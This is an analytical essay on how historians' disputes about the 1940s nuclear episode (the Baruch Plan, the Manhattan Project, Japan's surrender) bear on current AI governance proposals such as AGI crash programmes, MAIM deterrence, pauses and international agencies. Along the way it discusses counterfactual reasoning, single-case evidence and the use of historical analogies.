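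The two stories, once corrected, still show that leaders mattered, because Roosevelt and Churchill personally rejected Bohr's proposal and chose the surrender terms. But they no longer suggest that history depended on one persuasive visitor and one careless remark.

### When is it reasonable to rely on a synthesis?

An obvious reply is that people who are not historians have no choice. Ord covers neutron physics, factory costs, Soviet spying and the bombing of Japan in under fifty pages. If he had needed to check every statement against the documents, he would never have finished, and AI strategists would have lacked a useful report. Rhodes's book exists partly so that other people don't have to spend years in archives.

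Møller (2020), in *Feet of Clay?*, accepts much of this reply. He says social scientists need historians as gatekeepers, at least for distant periods, because few social scientists can read medieval Latin or judge what a medieval law code reveals about the society that produced it. But he opposes having a historian review every social science paper that draws on history. He thinks historians would be too hard on any attempt to generalise, and members of one school would be too hard on work that relied on another.

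He proposes four quick questions instead, which a reviewer can ask without knowing the subject:

- Do the factual claims rest mainly on historians' work, as opposed to other social scientists'?
- Is that work fairly recent?
- Does the author show some awareness that historians disagree, and try to judge between them?
- Does the author give page numbers?

One of Møller's examples is a 2015 article arguing that medieval European kingdoms worked rather like companies with shareholders. The article cited six authorities for the historical claim, but only two were historians, one a general historian and the other a historian of law. Both historians' works were old, and the article gave no page numbers. Møller treats such results as a warning sign that should lead a reviewer to ask for a better defence of the claim.

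Ord gives careful page references, so his two stories are easy to trace. Rhodes was a journalist and novelist before he wrote about the bomb, but his book is a serious history, and it wasn't written to prove a theory about technology. However, Ord's section on using the bomb relies on dated sources and handles disagreement among historians badly. Anyone who relies on Rhodes's 1986 book for the surrender is relying on a view that Rhodes himself no longer held by 2011, after reading Hasegawa.

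Evidence about the 1940s is also easier to check than evidence about the Middle Ages, because many of the important American documents are in print and in English. A strategist can read the Hyde Park aide-mémoire in two minutes and can find the relevant records of the Casablanca conference in an afternoon, in a volume that the State Department published in 1968. Japanese and Soviet records are much harder for an outsider to use. For example, it took a historian who could read Japanese to catch the words that Sadao Asada had added to a remark by the emperor. On questions that depend on those records, most strategists can do no better than read two experts who disagree and have checked each other's evidence.

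Relying on a synthesis is reasonable when historians don't dispute the claim, the claim belongs to the book's main subject, and no important new evidence has appeared since. Ord's use of Rhodes for the order in which physicists made their discoveries meets all three conditions. Relying on a synthesis is also fairly safe when the advice would stay the same if the claim were wrong. It is a poor idea when advice depends on one striking sentence, especially if that sentence comes from a participant telling a story about himself. A report usually contains only a few such sentences, and they are the ones to look up.

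Even good syntheses tend to sound too certain. *Bound to Happen* (Mukharji and Zeckhauser, 2019) describes an "explanation bias" that affects professional historians as well as everyone else. Because historians know how events turned out, they often underestimate how uncertain things were at the time and imply more confidence about causes than the evidence allows. A strategist who then shortens a long book to a few paragraphs will usually cut the qualifications first.

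In *The Problem of History Revisited*, Møller admits that he still struggles to follow his own advice and is tempted to write up results without the proper reservations. He partly blames a profession that rewards clear findings over uncertain ones. People who write for governments and AI companies are under at least as much pressure to be brief. But the reservations needn't take much space. With about ten more words, Ord could have said that Roosevelt gave Bohr a friendly hearing and rejected his idea three weeks later.

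## How much can a single case teach?

Even if historians settled all their disputes about the 1940s, strategists would still have only one attempt to put the bomb under international control while a single country had it. Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge this "n=1" problem in their study of that attempt. Because a single large shock could have changed the course of the episode, they advise readers not to use its outcome as their main evidence. They prefer to study the decisions along the way, including how leaders responded to information, formed beliefs and devised strategy.

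They are right about the outcome. Even if talks like these usually succeeded, a single attempt could easily be one of the failures. Someone who started with no idea of the success rate, and treated every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, would give the first attempt a one in two chance of success. After seeing it fail, they should give the next attempt a one in three chance, which is hardly a reason to give up.

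A single case is much more useful against a claim that something never happens. Anyone who thinks a government with a monopoly on a decisive weapon would never officially propose giving it up has to explain why the United States did so in June 1946, however half-hearted the offer was.

Studying the decisions within the episode helps too, but less than studying the same number of independent cases would, because the same few people made most of the decisions, with the same fears and information. Survey statisticians face a similar problem when they interview several members of one family. If *n* observations have an average correlation of *r*, they provide about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. Ten decisions with a correlation of 0.5 would be equivalent to fewer than two independent ones. Nobody can measure *r* for Truman's government, but it was surely well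 above zero.

### Testing an explanation inside one case

The better reason to study a case in detail is that an explanation usually implies more than the outcome. If it is right, other things should also have happened, and historians can check whether they did. Political scientists call this process tracing. Some of these checks are "hoop tests", which an explanation must pass to survive. Others look for "smoking gun" evidence, which strongly favours one explanation if found, but whose absence proves little.

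The claim that Bernard Baruch ruined a plan the Soviet Union would otherwise have accepted has to pass a test of the first kind. If it is right, Soviet objections in 1946 should have been mainly about what Baruch added. Andrei Gromyko did object to losing the veto, but he also objected to international ownership and late American disarmament, both of which were already in the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. So the claim does badly on this test, although Gromyko's stated objections may not have been Stalin's real ones. His objections don't rule out the milder claim that Baruch made a bad situation worse.

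Evidence can also favour one explanation without ruling out its rival. *What's So Different About a Counterfactual?* (Lebow, 2000) gives an example from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Former Kennedy administration officials and many scholars believed that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had sent missiles to Cuba because he thought Kennedy was weak. Soviet evidence that emerged under Gorbachev suggested nearly the opposite, that Khrushchev sent the missiles because he feared Kennedy was preparing to invade Cuba, and sent them secretly because he feared Kennedy would use the navy to stop them.

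Bayes' rule gives the amount by which such evidence should change somebody's mind:

odds afterwards = odds before × (probability of the evidence if A is true ÷ probability of the evidence if B is true)

Suppose a historian starts out thinking the two explanations are equally likely. She thinks a secret deployment was 80% likely if Khrushchev feared the American navy, but only 40% likely if he thought Kennedy was weak, since he could then have sent the missiles openly. Secrecy is twice as likely under the first explanation, so her confidence in that explanation should rise from 50% to 67%. The percentages are made up, but arguing about them is more productive than arguing about whether secrecy "proves" anything.

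This method needs evidence that may not exist. For their book on Cold War crises, Lebow and Janice Gross Stein searched archives in four countries and interviewed former officials, but they found no hard evidence of the motives for some key decisions. They suspect that Khrushchev himself was never clear about which of his goals mattered most. Stalin's motives in 1946 are at least as hard to recover.

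### Near-misses and hypothetical histories

Organisations often have to learn from events that have happened to them once or not at all. *Learning from samples of one or fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) describes two ways to do this. An organisation can experience an event more richly, by recording more of its details and getting several people to interpret it. It can also simulate experience, by studying near misses and working through hypothetical histories.

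The argument for simulation is that what happened was only one of the things that could have happened, and not necessarily the most likely. If a company survived a gamble that had a 90% chance of ruining it, its history is misleading, and the near-misses may be a better guide.

Airlines rely on close calls because crashes are too rare to teach them enough. Claims Journal's *Airlines Learn From Accident Close Calls, Room for Improvement Still Needed* (2015) describes one month of surveillance at four airports that recorded some risky situations but no taxiway collisions. A safety officer could take the month as proof that the system works or as a warning that it nearly failed.

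How people interpret a near-miss affects what they do next. *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015), a post on Bruce Schneier's security blog, quotes research on hurricane evacuation, cruises in hurricane season and deep-water oil drilling. People who saw a near-miss as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions, while those who saw it as a disaster avoided were more likely to do nothing.

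The attempted coup in Tokyo on the night of August 14, 1945, is a near miss of this kind. Rebel officers seized the palace grounds and searched for the recording of Hirohito's surrender broadcast, but never found it. A strategist who believes that the bombs made surrender certain can reasonably point out that senior commanders refused to join the coup, which collapsed by morning, while one who thinks the surrender was fragile can just as reasonably point out that the announcement depended on a well-hidden recording. The coup shows that the war might not have ended on August 15, but we can't infer from it how likely that was.

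March and colleagues also distinguish reliable learning, which leaves an organisation's members with a shared understanding of what happened, from valid learning, which helps them predict or control what happens next. An organisation can easily have one without the other. For about two decades, most Americans shared an understanding of Hiroshima that relied heavily on Henry Stimson's article.

### Rules for a sound counterfactual

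Some historians would rather avoid counterfactuals altogether. In a class published by Edge (2015), the psychologist Philip Tetlock contrasted E. H. Carr, who thought counterfactuals were a frivolous parlour game, with the economic historian Robert Fogel, who realised that every causal claim about the past depends on one. Tetlock sided with Fogel. The claim that Baruch's terms caused the Soviet refusal, for example, implies that other terms might have got a different answer.

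Since historians can't avoid counterfactuals, they need a way to tell good ones from bad. Tetlock and the political scientist Aaron Belkin proposed six rules in 1996, which Virmajoki (2020), in *Squeezing Water out of Stones*, quotes and criticises:

1. Clarity: specify what changes and what result should follow.
2. Logical consistency: the principles that connect the change to the result must be compatible with each other and with the change itself.
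3. Historical consistency: alter as few well-established facts as possible.
4. Theoretical consistency: use principles that fit well-established theories.
5. Statistical consistency: use principles that fit well-established statistical generalisations.
6. Projectability: find other things the principles imply, and check them against real evidence.

The rule about logical consistency is the least obvious. Fogel argued that the American economy would have grown only slightly more slowly in the nineteenth century without railways, partly because somebody would have invented the car engine sooner. The philosopher Jon Elster objected that a theory of invention strong enough to predict cars fifty years early should also predict railways.

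Boaz Barak's counterfactual of a world without the Manhattan Project has a similar problem. He expects that bombs would still have been built later. If the principle that what can be built will be built is strong enough to guarantee those bombs, it should also have led to an American one.

Virmajoki thinks such objections ask too much. We can ask what would have happened if a car had hit a wall at 40 km/h instead of 100 without explaining why it was going slower. In the same way, Barak could remove the Manhattan Project and leave everything else unchanged. This works for the car, but the effects of removing the Manhattan Project depend on why it didn't happen. If Roosevelt had died in 1941 and his successor had no interest in physics, other governments' calculations would have stayed much the same. If an honest estimate of the cost had deterred Roosevelt, it might have deterred Britain and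 the Soviet Union too.

Lebow is sceptical of changing one thing and holding the rest constant. He considers the claim that Richard Nixon would have bombed the missiles in Cuba if he had won the 1960 election. Nixon was more hawkish than Kennedy, but for that reason he might also have sent American troops to support the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961. With Castro gone, there would have been no communist Cuba to put missiles in.

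Long chains of events are also less likely than they seem. Lebow imagines that Mozart lives to 65 and changes European art so much that nationalism stays mild and neither world war happens. If each of five steps has a 50% chance, the whole chain has about a 3% chance. With eight steps, the chance falls to about 0.4%.

The hope that a later bomb could have made international control possible depends on at least four steps. The United States doesn't build the bomb during the war, nobody else builds one before Stalin dies, his successors want an agreement, and Washington offers terms they can accept. If each step has a 50% chance, the chance of all four is about 6%. But this is the chance of only one route to an agreement, and there may have been others. Someone multiplying probabilities in 1938 would have found what actually happened just as unlikely.

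None of these rules can make historians agree. Tetlock and Belkin worried that each school of thought "can foster its own favorite set of supporting counterfactuals". Ian Lustick found a similar selection problem in the use of historians' books. Tetlock and Belkin hoped to expose the bad counterfactuals by testing the principles on new evidence. Lebow doubts that this works in international relations, where fifty years of research had produced no established laws. Virmajoki is less troubled and would set out the rival possibilities side by side. That is more honest than choosing a favourite, but a strategist still needs some idea of which possibilities were likely.

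### How experts judge what was inevitable

Experts' sense of what was likely depends partly on how they are asked. In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (2001), Tetlock and Lebow tested this by asking foreign policy specialists about the Cuban missile crisis, which lasted thirteen days and ended peacefully. They asked when some kind of peaceful ending became inevitable, and also when all the more violent endings became impossible.

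Logically, these are the same question. If an expert thinks peace was 70% likely on a given day, the probabilities of the violent endings must add up to 30%. But the experts' answers were systematically inconsistent, even though the two questions were almost side by side in the questionnaire. They thought the outcome was much less settled when considering the violent alternatives.

The gap widened when Tetlock and Lebow broke those alternatives into smaller groups. The experts had to consider fighting that stayed in the Caribbean or spread, caused fewer than 100 casualties or more, and involved conventional or nuclear weapons. This "unpacking" raised the total probability they gave to a violent ending, so their probabilities for peace and violence added up to more than 100%.

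Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler had found the same effect on a simpler question in 1994. People estimated that 58% of American deaths were from natural causes. When others gave separate estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, the averages were 22%, 18% and 33%, which add up to 73%. Naming a possibility brings it to mind and makes it seem more likely.

Experts who were strongly committed to a general law of politics and preferred tidy explanations were also more likely to reject the idea that history had nearly gone another way. So one expert can be too sure that an outcome had to happen, while another who has spent weeks imagining alternatives may give all of them too much weight. Tetlock and Lebow recommend moving back and forth between asking why the outcome happened and asking how it could have been different.

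It is easy to misjudge the Baruch Plan's chances. A reader who stops at Zaidi and Dafoe's word "overdetermined" may think that success was impossible, while one who studies their list of more favourable alternative histories may become too hopeful. A strategist could ask colleagues to estimate the chance of failure as of June 1946, then the chance of each route to success, and have them revise the numbers until they add up to 100%. The estimates would still be guesses, but they would be consistent with each other.

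### Korea, Munich and Dien Bien Phu in 1965

Political leaders use precedents under more pressure than people answering a questionnaire. In *Analogies at War* (1992), Yuen Foong Khong used declassified records and interviews with former officials to study how leaders used precedents in 1965, when President Lyndon Johnson sent large numbers of American ground troops to fight in Vietnam.

Three precedents mattered most. At Munich in 1938, Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia, and war came anyway. In Korea in 1950, American troops stopped a communist invasion of the south, but China entered the war when the Americans advanced towards its border. At Dien Bien Phu in 1954, Vietnamese communist forces defeated a French garrison, and France gave up the war.

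Khong argues that officials used such precedents to define the situation, judge the stakes and find a possible response, and then to estimate whether each option would succeed, decide whether it was morally right and identify its dangers.

The Korean War analogy did all six in 1965. Officials who had Korea in mind saw the war in Vietnam as an invasion from the north, not a civil war. They thought the stakes were global, that sending troops was right, and that it would probably work. They also feared that too much force would bring China in, as it had in Korea. Khong thinks the analogy explains why Johnson sent troops and why he rejected much heavier bombing of North Vietnam.

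George Ball, the Under Secretary of State, tried to correct the comparison. In a long memo in October 1964, he pointed out that the United States had fought in Korea with a United Nations mandate and the support of many other countries. South Korea had a stable government, and a large army had openly invaded it. None of this was true of South Vietnam. Ball thought France's defeat was the better guide.

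McGeorge Bundy, who had put together Stimson's article on Hiroshima, was now Johnson's national security adviser. In his memo of June 30, 1965, *France in Vietnam, 1954, and the U.S. in Vietnam, 1965: A Useful Analogy?*, he argued that the analogy wasn't useful. France had fought for seven years to restore colonial rule against a communist-led movement for national independence, he wrote, while the United States was there for a different purpose. He gave much less attention to what the two wars had in common, including the same enemy, fighting on the same ground with methods that had already beaten a Western army.

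Ball's list of differences did not persuade his colleagues to give up the Korean analogy, but Bundy's list was enough for them to dismiss the French one. Khong explains this with research on how people process information. They tend to choose a precedent by its surface resemblance to the present, fit new facts into it, and keep it even when the facts don't fit. Personal experience probably made this worse, since Dean Rusk, the Secretary of State, had helped manage American policy in the Korean War.

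Khong argues that Johnson's advisers didn't choose precedents just to justify what they already wanted, because they used the same precedents in private, where they had no public to convince. Also, an official who only wanted an excuse for war would not have needed to cite the Korean War as a reason to fear Chinese intervention, since that fear limited what he could do.

This is a good reply, but it only partly answers the objection. Officials also try to persuade each other in private meetings, and Bundy's memo looks a good deal like advocacy. Johnson had other reasons for restraint, including China's warnings at the time and his wish to protect his domestic programme. Korea probably did influence the decision, but nobody can say how different it would have been without Korea.

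Each generation also draws on different precedents. Jeffrey Record, who has studied how Munich and Vietnam influenced American decisions to use force, warns about future leaders who will reason from Cold War analogies but know little about the Cold War. Most people who now cite the Baruch Plan learned about it from books, so they lack Rusk's personal attachment to a precedent, but they also lack his knowledge of the details.

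### Listing likenesses and differences

The Harvard scholars Richard Neustadt and Ernest May designed a method for officials in this position. In *Thinking in Time* (1986), they advise starting with what is known about the present situation, what is unclear and what people presume. When somebody mentions a precedent, the group should write down how it resembles the present and how it differs before discussing what to do, because people who already favour an option will list only the similarities or only the differences.

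The table applies this to the Baruch Plan and a possible agreement on AI. The first four comparisons come from Zaidi and Dafoe. Neustadt and May meant their categories for the present, but the last column applies them to the past.

| Point of comparison | Likeness or difference? | What do historians know about 1946? |
|---|---|---|
| The science is complex and changing quickly | Likeness | Known |
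| Countries compete for the lead | Likeness | Known |
| Who develops the technology | Difference: governments then, mainly private companies now | Known |
| What the public has seen it do | Difference: it had destroyed two cities then, and may cause no comparable harm before governments act now | Known |
| Would the leading country offer terms its rival could accept? | Nobody can say yet | Unclear |
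| Would the rival accept any terms at all? | Nobody can say yet | Presumed |

The precedent is least useful for the last two questions, which matter most to a negotiator. A longer list of known similarities wouldn't make up for that.

Neustadt and May also recommend asking what new facts would change somebody's mind. They call this "Alexander's question", after Russell Alexander, a public health professor who advised the American government on swine flu in 1976. A soldier had died of it in New Jersey, and officials remembered the influenza of 1918, which killed about half a million Americans. Alexander wanted to know what evidence would make the government stockpile its vaccine instead of giving it to everyone. Nobody pursued the question, and the government vaccinated about 40 million people against an epidemic that never came.

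### What if there are no more cases?

Careful lists and well-made counterfactuals don't enlarge the sample, so they are no substitute for twenty more attempts at international control. Some mathematics suggests that the problem is worse than it looks. In *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, Mossel and Ohannessian (2019) prove that no method can reliably learn the probability of an outcome missing from a sample, to within a given percentage of its true value, unless it makes assumptions about how rare outcomes are related to common ones.

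Their proof concerns independent draws from a source that never changes, which is a far easier problem than learning from history. So a strategist who gives a probability for the success of an AI treaty is relying mostly on assumptions, and would be even if there had been several Baruch Plans. The best response is to state those assumptions. For example, a strategist might assume that agreements get easier when rivals are about equally strong, then look for evidence in other negotiations, including some unrelated to weapons.

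Looking at other technologies helps a little. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that the next best comparison may be the campaign to put aviation under international control between 1920 and 1945, which also failed. But several of the same governments took part in both efforts, so the second failure adds less evidence than an independent case would. Aircraft were also already carrying passengers and mail around the world. This makes them more like AI than the bomb was in 1946, but less useful for checking what went wrong with the Baruch Plan.

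## Which AI strategies would change if the history were read differently?

A strategist can test how much a proposal depends on the history of the 1940s by substituting a rival reading and checking whether the advice still makes sense. If it does, the precedent was only an illustration, and strategists can act on the proposal without settling the historians' dispute. Otherwise, the proposal is only as reliable as the reading behind it. Most current AI proposals depend on the history less than their language suggests, with some important exceptions.

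### A Manhattan Project for AI

The first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) is that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems at least as good as people at every mental task. The government would sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies. The defence secretary would also give the industry's orders a "DX rating", so that suppliers fill them before other customers' orders. All 12 members of the commission, which advises Congress, voted to submit the report.

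The commissioners seem to use the Manhattan Project as shorthand for a well-funded programme with priority access to supplies, and they give no historical argument with this recommendation. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, came closer to a historical premise when he told Reuters that the first countries to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power.

Officials have since used the comparison more freely. Energy Secretary Chris Wright wrote that "The AI race is the second Manhattan project", according to The Hill's *Trump Energy secretary*. The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), an order President Trump signed that November, calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" and describes that project as "instrumental to our victory in World War II".

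Trump compared the Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project. Historians disagree about how instrumental that project was to victory in the Second World War, but the Genesis Mission would be the same whichever of them is right. It is a plan to train AI models on the government's scientific data and use them to speed up research. Zhang (2026) reports in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* that its aim is to double scientific productivity within a decade. Scientific American's *U.S. Launches Apollo-Style Mission to Harness AI and Big Data* compares it to the moon programme instead, and Trump could have done the same without changing the plan.

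The comparison with the Manhattan Project is also wrong about scale. The Genesis Mission order set no budget, and in July 2026 the White House announced more than $5 billion for the mission (*Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission*, 2026). At its peak the Manhattan Project took about 0.4% of GDP, which today would be roughly $125 billion a year.

The commission's recommendation is more vulnerable to historians' disputes, because it is explicitly about racing. Haydn Belfield argues that in the Manhattan Project the Americans raced a German programme that had stayed small, and were slow to check on it. If that is the right lesson, Congress should first find out whether China is racing to AGI. The commissioners write in their introduction that China is subsidising several industries, including AI, to dominate them globally. That is evidence of rivalry, but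 a government can subsidise chips and robots without running a crash programme to build AGI.

The value of winning such a race also depends on how the history is read. If Japan surrendered largely because of the Soviet attack, the bomb is a weaker example of a decisive lead. The American lead also failed to get the Soviet Union to agree to the Baruch Plan. Someone who accepts this needs another reason to think that a lead in AGI would be worth more than a lead in bombs. A fairly good reason is that AGI might speed up every other kind of military research, but that is a forecast about AI, and the Manhattan Project provides no evidence for it.

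Leon Sigal's reading, in which the Manhattan Project's managers kept reasons for restraint from Truman, affects how a crash programme should be set up but doesn't count against starting one. Trump's order requires the Energy Secretary, whose department runs the Genesis Mission, to report every year on its computing platform, users, research results and partnerships. It doesn't require him to say whether a rival is still racing or whether the work should continue. This is normal for a science programme, but in a race to AGI it would make the people with the most to lose from stopping responsible for finding reasons to stop.

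### Deterrence between AI powers

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reject the commission's proposal. They argue that China could see a huge American AI project by satellite and would not wait quietly for the United States to gain control of a superintelligence, an AI far better than people at nearly everything.

"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes using the threat of sabotage as a deterrent, an adaptation of nuclear deterrence that it calls mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). States would first spy on a rival's project that threatened to get far ahead. They could then secretly tamper with the AI's training, openly attack the data centres' cooling or power supply, and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. To keep this arrangement stable, the paper recommends that governments make clear how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, allow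 some inspection, and agree not to fortify their projects.

Their historical premise is that the pursuit of a nuclear monopoly "eventually gave way to the standoff of deterrence". They add that states came to accept that a bid for dominance could provoke a pre-emptive strike.

The end of the American monopoly fits this premise badly. The Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project, copied the bomb and tested its own, but it didn't deter or sabotage the project. Several American generals favoured attacking the Soviet Union before that test, but the government never did. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two cases in which people contemplated preventive attacks. The philosopher Bertrand Russell did so, but he had no control over nuclear weapons. The American government considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but didn't act.

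When a great power at peace saw a rival getting ahead in nuclear weapons, it usually tried to catch up. States have sabotaged nuclear programmes in other circumstances. The Allies attacked Germany's heavy water supply in Norway when they were already at war with Germany, and the Stuxnet computer worm damaged an enrichment plant in Iran, which had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

On this reading, the case against an American AGI project still holds, because the project would probably not produce a lasting monopoly. But the prediction that China would sabotage the project no longer follows from the nuclear precedent. China would be more likely to respond with a crash programme of its own.

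Their claim that states accepted mutual vulnerability is also doubtful. They cite the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences. But they also mention the Strategic Defense Initiative, which President Reagan announced in 1983 and which aimed to make nuclear missiles obsolete by intercepting them. The political scientist Brendan Green has argued that the United States kept looking for a nuclear advantage even in the 1970s.

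If the acceptance was grudging and temporary, it isn't enough for states to "collectively recognize their strategic situation", which is all that "Superintelligence Strategy" says MAIM requires. Governments would have a strong motive to fortify their data centres in secret, and somebody would have to keep checking that they hadn't.

Hendrycks and colleagues could give up both premises and still have an argument, because most of their case concerns present technology. They say that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles, and that building one underground could take three to five times as long. They also think a single unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most AI companies.

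Other writers dispute the plan on similar grounds. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by a RAND researcher, argues that the threat isn't credible because neither the United States nor China could carry out the necessary attacks without nuclear weapons. *Against Racing to AGI* (2025) is more favorable to deterrence but predicts that it would slow AI development rather than stop it for good. It also warns that if AI projects became very hard to hack or sabotage, a missile strike would be the only remaining threat, and that situation would be dangerously unstable.

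James Fearon, a contributor to Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), doesn't expect advanced AI to end mutual nuclear vulnerability. If he is right, a country with nuclear weapons has less to fear from a rival's lead in AI and less reason to risk war by attacking that rival.

So the deterrence proposal doesn't depend on the 1940s, but the history it cites makes it look better tested than it is. Two other precedents in the paper are purely illustrative. According to the paper, the Non-Proliferation Treaty united the powers to keep bomb material away from terrorists. The treaty was mainly about governments, and American officials in the 1960s were worried about countries such as Sweden, Japan and West Germany, as Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* describes. This mistake doesn't weaken the proposal to track AI chips, which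 depends on chips being physical objects that few companies can make.

The paper also calls for governments to tolerate no more than about a three in a million chance of losing control of an AI. This number comes from the physicist Arthur Compton, who supposedly set it as the limit for the risk that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. The paper says he did so after Germany's defeat, but Compton and Oppenheimer discussed the danger in 1942, and the number comes from a magazine article published in 1959. Hans Bethe, who checked the physics at the time, later said there had never been a real chance of ignition. A limit of three in a million might still be a good idea.

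### A Baruch Plan or an atomic agency for AI

People who want an international agreement on AI take at least four different pieces of advice from the Baruch Plan.

Hatz reports that the RAND study by Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues, *Insights from Nuclear History for AI Governance* (2025), warns against locking in one country's lead. ControlAI, meanwhile, wants to make giving up sovereignty easier. The 2026 post *you need to know about the baruch plan* describes the 1949 Soviet nuclear test as ending the chance for a central atomic authority, which suggests that governments should reach an agreement before a second country catches up.

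Rufo Guerreschi runs the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, a group of ten international organisations. He is trying to reach about a dozen people who might persuade Trump to lead a treaty with China. He points out that Baruch presented the original plan on the day Trump was born.

The table shows how each piece of advice fares under the three readings of why control failed.

| Advice | American terms were to blame | Stalin would always have refused | The situation ruled out agreement |
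|---|---|---|---|
| Don't lock in one country's lead | Follows | Achieves nothing until the rival wants a deal | Helps, but the lead is a problem whatever the treaty says |
| Make giving up sovereignty easier | Helps a little | Achieves nothing until the rival wants a deal | Helps very little |
| Agree before the rival catches up | Follows | Depends on who governs the rival | Reverses, because agreement is easier between equals |
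| Persuade the leader of the leading country | Follows, if he then offers better terms | The other leader is the one to persuade | Helps very little |

The advice about timing changes the most. If a better American offer could have worked in 1946, every year of delay was a loss, and a government that leads in AI today should hurry to propose an agreement. If the situation ruled out agreement, the Soviet test did not end a chance for one. The test was a step towards the rough equality in which the two countries limited their missiles in 1972. A strategist who believes this would spend the next few years on ways to verify an agreement and would worry less about acting too late.

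The RAND study relies on two readings of the history at once. Its lesson about locking in a lead holds only if American terms were a main cause of the failure. But Boudreaux and colleagues also argue, in Hatz's summary, that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the bomb spreading. In line with this structural reading, they think a broad agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an idea of "AI stability". Both readings could be partly true, but the first suggests that a government with a lead should offer better terms now, while the second suggests that even good terms may be premature.

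The Non-Proliferation Treaty also shows that countries sometimes accept terms that preserve another country's advantage. Nearly every country joined, although the treaty let only five keep nuclear weapons. Many of the others got help with nuclear power in return, along with some assurance that their neighbours wouldn't build a bomb. The lesson about locking in a lead is therefore easier to defend if it applies only to the leader's main rival, which has the most to lose.

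ControlAI's advice is hard to support under any of the three readings. It describes giving up control of weapons as "largely symbolic", mainly a signal that a country has ceded authority. But in 1946, giving up control would have exposed Soviet factories to attack and left the United States without atomic bombs. An AI agreement that opened secret data centres to foreigners would carry similar risks however it was presented.

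Guerreschi's campaign fits the first reading best. But Truman did propose a plan, and a campaigner who persuades a president to make an offer still has to worry about its terms.

Other people prefer the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) notes that the UN Secretary-General backed the idea of a similar watchdog for AI in June 2023. Three leaders of OpenAI suggested something like it the same year. The agency has inspected nuclear plants for decades, so it seems a safer precedent than a plan that failed.

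The superpowers supported the International Atomic Energy Agency partly because it would mostly inspect other countries. If the agency could not have succeeded otherwise, an AI agency on the same model would inspect middle-sized powers while the United States and China went on as before. An agency with real authority over those two countries would be closer to the one the Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed, which nobody has managed to create.

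Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, avoids most of this difficulty. He thinks a structure like the nuclear one may suit AI that threatens broad harm, needs substantial resources, and uses physical assets that others can monitor. AI that poses little risk could have rules more like the Internet's. For AI that is both dangerous and easy to get, the approach governments took to genetic engineering might work better. These conditions all concern AI, so new evidence from Stalin's papers wouldn't affect them.

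### Pausing or slowing down

Of the arguments about pausing AI, Boaz Barak's argument against a pause is the most vulnerable to a different reading of the history. The bomb's wartime history gives him little support if small decisions could have shifted its date by months or years.

Later nuclear history also counts against his rule that what can be built will be built. In the 1960s Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, thought that eight more countries might have nuclear weapons by 1973, with many others following as the cost fell by a factor of two to five. Asterisk lists the eight as China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. By 1973 only China and almost certainly Israel had nuclear weapons. India tested a bomb the following year, and South Africa built a few and later dismantled them. The other four never built any, although all had the necessary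 science and industry.

The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated, mostly tacitly, to bring this about. American protection probably mattered as well, since several of the countries on the list were American allies. This is better evidence for restraint than anything from the war years. But it concerns countries that chose not to follow, while a pause on the most advanced AI would have to restrain the leading countries.

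Hendrycks and colleagues object to pauses for a different reason. They say a voluntary halt resembles earlier arms-control dilemmas, because each side would suspect the other of secret work and carry on. Even a treaty would be "toothless" without a way to verify it. The structural reading of 1946 supports this argument well, but the argument is weaker if the talks failed because the Americans offered poor terms.

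They don't discuss the nuclear case that most resembles a voluntary pause. In November 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a treaty. The halt lasted almost three years without a treaty, longer than the objection implies. Then in September 1961 the Soviet Union resumed with a large series of tests that it had prepared in secret, which is exactly the risk the objection is about. Large nuclear explosions are much easier to detect than the training of an AI model, so a similar halt for AI might not last as long.

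*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a much longer halt, potentially of decades, until developers know how to build superintelligence safely. It includes a draft treaty and a series of stages leading up to it. Its supporters accept that the halt would give up the American lead and that verification could leak sensitive information, but they think racing would be more dangerous. That judgement depends on how dangerous superintelligence is, and a different reading of the 1940s would not change that danger.

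The history matters more to how to get the treaty signed. If American terms caused the Baruch Plan to fail, the United States should offer to give up its lead early. If the situation ruled out agreement, the leaks are the bigger worry. If the rival government doesn't want an agreement, the early stages should be worth carrying out even without one.

### Critics who reject the comparison

Some writers think AI and nuclear technology are too different for nuclear history to guide AI strategy. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn make this case in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They argue that people can copy technical knowledge and trained models indefinitely, that companies have commercial reasons to make their models widely available, and that chips may not remain a bottleneck if future progress depends less on computing power. They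 also think a country gains strategic value from AI gradually, whereas its first nuclear weapon changes its position at once.

These are good reasons not to imitate nuclear institutions, and the ease of copying AI models is a particularly strong one. A thief who steals a model can run as many copies as the available chips allow, whereas a government that stole a bomb in 1946 would have had only one bomb.

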